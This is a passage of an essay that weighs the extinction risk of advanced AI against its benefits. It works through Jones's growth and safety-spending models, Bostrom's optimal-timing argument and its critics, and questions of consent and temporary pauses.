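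Risks also accumulate with each new system. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström (2025) warns in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* against applying such a figure to every new model separately. If 35 releases each carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than survival.

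### How much risk economic growth is worth

AI could also make people much richer. In 2023 the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives a year of life with consumption c the value

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

and gives death a value of zero. The number γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

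The constant ū determines how good it is to be alive at all. The regulators' figure of $10 million per life comes to $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, ū must be 7 to match that figure, and the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year of life is then worth 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become.

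This ceiling explains most of Jones's result. Unlimited wealth would improve life by a sixth, while extinction would destroy all of it.

In one version of the model, society takes a single risk when it adopts the AI, and growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year. Jones discounts each future year by 2 percent, half for impatience (net of new births) and half because 1 percent of people die each year. With a discount rate d and a growth rate g, the total value of the future when γ is 2 is 7/d − 1/(d + g):

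Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

Adopting the AI is worthwhile if (1 − risk) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the total would rise only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

In the other version, the risk continues for as long as the AI runs. The AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, and society chooses when to stop it. Society should stop when a year of life is worth more than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is ten years' consumption. People approach that point as they get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. When γ is 1, they reach it after 40 years, with consumption up 55-fold and a total extinction risk of 33 percent. When γ is 2, they reach it after four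 and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent.

| γ | Continuing risk, 10% growth | Single risk, 10% growth | Single risk, infinite consumption | Single risk, 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

(For the single risk, Jones used 1.01 instead of 1.) If the continuing risk were 2 percent a year instead of 1, society should never start the AI at any of these values of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses the model to show what the answer depends on. When γ is 1 or less, the model implies that any risk short of certain death is worth taking in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, as most people probably would, and notes that much of economics uses higher values. Faster growth alone therefore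 seems to justify a risk of a few percent at most.

The continuing-risk version also leaves out growth that would happen without advanced AI. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include this growth and found a weaker case for accepting high risks. Houlden also added the option of pausing for safety work and, after correcting a programming error in 2025, found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

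### Why longer lives change the answer

In the last column of the table, AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, and the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. A second century of life may be worth nearly as much as the first, while a second car is worth less than the first. The benefit is also measured in years of life, which are what extinction takes away. Someone who cares only about total years of life would accept up to a 50 percent chance of death to double them.

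Giving more weight to the future strengthens this result. When Jones lowered the discount rate, the acceptable risk rose above 90 percent, because every later generation would also live longer.

That conclusion assumes that the death rate will never fall without the risky AI, which seems doubtful. If researchers with narrower tools would also halve it, but fifty years later, the acceptable risk in Jones's model with γ at 2 falls from 29 to about 20 percent in the ordinary case, and from 91 to about 22 percent in the low-discount case. Most of the benefit to future generations disappears because they would have had longer lives anyway.

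### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. The paper starts with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people. The United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

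In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction in ten years' time is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent. Jones also ran the model with many random combinations of assumptions. The best spending rate averaged above 8 percent, and in most cases it was at least 1 percent, or around $290 billion a year for the United States. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

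The model's weakest input is how much the spending reduces the risk, because there are hardly any data on this. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the optimal amount to spend in the model is zero. Someone who rejects a pause could still accept this argument, because safety spending does not require giving up the benefits of AI.

### What waiting costs people alive now

Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, considers what people would lose without it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the decision to develop superintelligence to a patient's decision about risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might develop medicine that prevents most of those deaths.

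The first model is simple. People now have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for ever, they would have about 1,400. Building superintelligence at once therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

In this figure, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. If people discount future years by 3 percent annually, their remaining life is worth about 18 years without the new medicine and 33 with it, and the limit falls to 44 percent. That is still high, but less than half the undiscounted figure.

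Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of dying in a catastrophe by more than it adds to the chance of dying of something else first. In the version without discounting, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m1 is the rate afterwards, and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1,400. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, people should launch at a risk of about 19 percent. If it cuts the risk by half each year, they should wait until it is 3.4 percent. Slow research means launching at a higher risk, because further waiting gains so little.

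The death rate in this formula seems too high. A rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, while the real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the formula implies. With the present death rate and research that cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the launch threshold falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Under Bostrom's assumptions, people should immediately launch a system with the 13 percent risk of the four-premise example, but with the real death rate they should wait roughly five to seven years.

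Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research will go fastest once general AI exists and researchers can study it directly. In many of them, the best course is to hurry to that point and then pause for a few months or years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei makes a similar case for slowing down late. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from a source other than general AI would justify a much longer wait, perhaps fifty years. Medical success with narrow AI would therefore weaken the case for hurrying.

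### Replies to Bostrom

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people who already exist, and most of the criticism is about that choice. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the paper's moral view overall, but that it could be part of a more complicated view and was worth working out. Another reader defended the choice as closer to how people behave. People are having fewer and fewer children, and respondents in a survey by Schubert and colleagues did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way.

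In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that people's preferences resemble the model. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom lends it some support by noting that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom's paper does include a version of the model in which each extra year is worth less than the last, but the value falls much more slowly than the value of extra income does in Jones's preferred cases.

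The calculations also treat a 19 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 19 percent of people, about 1.5 billion. Few would approve of a medical programme that was certain to kill 1.5 billion people, however long the survivors lived. Jones acknowledges that *The A.I. Dilemma* makes the same assumption, and that many people would be more cautious about extinction.

Bostrom states that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. One reader predicted that people would quote it as if it did. In *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) headed a summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although the next line mentioned a possible slowdown at the end.

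### Counting future generations

Bostrom had reached nearly the opposite conclusion two decades earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses many of those lives, but extinction would lose all of them. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the total, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put the safety of technological development ahead of its speed.

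The two papers do not contradict each other, because their calculations cover different people. Humanity as a whole loses only a little time in a delay, even though anyone who dies during it loses everything the new medicine could have offered them.

Even on the wider view, waiting for ever would be a mistake if other dangers, such as war or engineered diseases, could end civilisation first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such dangers against the risk from AI. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, superintelligence would remove them, and safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10 percent a year, then humanity should launch superintelligence when its risk is just under 1 percent. If the risk starts at 13 percent, reaching that level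 would take about 25 years, compared with the wait of five to seven years that suits people alive today.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects the wider view altogether and argues that AI should be judged by the methods people use for housing, medicine or war, not by a special standard. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that democratic governments cannot base policy on the longtermist argument, since it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. But they find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. So rejecting *Astronomical Waste* does not show that present policy is cautious enough.

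### A probability that nobody can supply

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and Häggström points out that nobody has a reliable one for the release of a new model. The first nuclear test, in 1945, also went ahead without a reliable probability. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but ended their report by recommending further work.

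A decision may not need an exact figure, though, only a judgement about whether the risk is above or below the break-even point. If AI would save a million lives a year, that point is 0.25 percent. The median researcher gave 5 percent in one survey question, which is twenty times higher. Someone who is nearly sure that the danger is imaginary may still have to put the risk above 0.25 percent, because a 1 in 40 chance that the worried experts are right, and that the true risk is 10 percent, already contributes that much.

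When the benefit is a much longer life for everyone, the break-even risk of extinction is somewhere in the tens of percent. Informed people's estimates fall on both sides of that figure, so the calculation cannot settle whether the risk is worth taking. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, which seems sensible when the people taking the risk know most about it.

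Expected deaths are also a poor guide when the probability is very small. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but Häggström would not forbid a technology for that reason alone, because philosophers still disagree about how to treat tiny chances of huge losses.

### Consent

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

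Individual consent cannot be the rule, because no large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto. Häggström wants democratic consent instead, and in the reply to Bostrom suggests a solid majority of the world's population. No institution could hold such a vote at present. People who will die of cancer during a delay have not consented to it either, and their interests differ from other people's. A healthy majority could vote for a delay that a sick minority would not survive. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from an early launch, and in Jones's model, too, poorer people accept more risk for faster growth.

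Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision. That is reasonable, but the comparison with surgery is an argument against a company acting on the analysis alone, because a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even after calculating that the operation would lengthen the patient's life.

### Delays that end and delays that do not

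Unlike extinction, a delay can be ended if it turns out to be unnecessary. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that when some of a transformative technology's harms are irreversible, it can be best to adopt it later, because waiting gives people time to learn about those harms.

Delaying superintelligence by a year would allow at most about 62 million deaths that it could have prevented, or 0.78 percent of the world's population. This assumes it would prevent every death from its first day. Counting each life equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points. If the system would save only a million people a year, a reduction of 0.0125 percentage points is enough.

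Bostrom's best reply is that a pause might never end. Officials who are neither old nor ill could keep deciding that next year would be safer, or a temporary ban could become permanent. For people alive now, missing a 1,400-year life would be almost as bad as dying, so they would gain almost nothing from a pause that cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points but had a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent. The pause would still be good for later generations, who could repeal the ban. Bostrom is more comfortable with pauses that end by themselves, as when a leading company uses up its lead on safety work and its rivals catch up. An international agreement could also include an expiry date, so that governments would have to make the case again to extend it.
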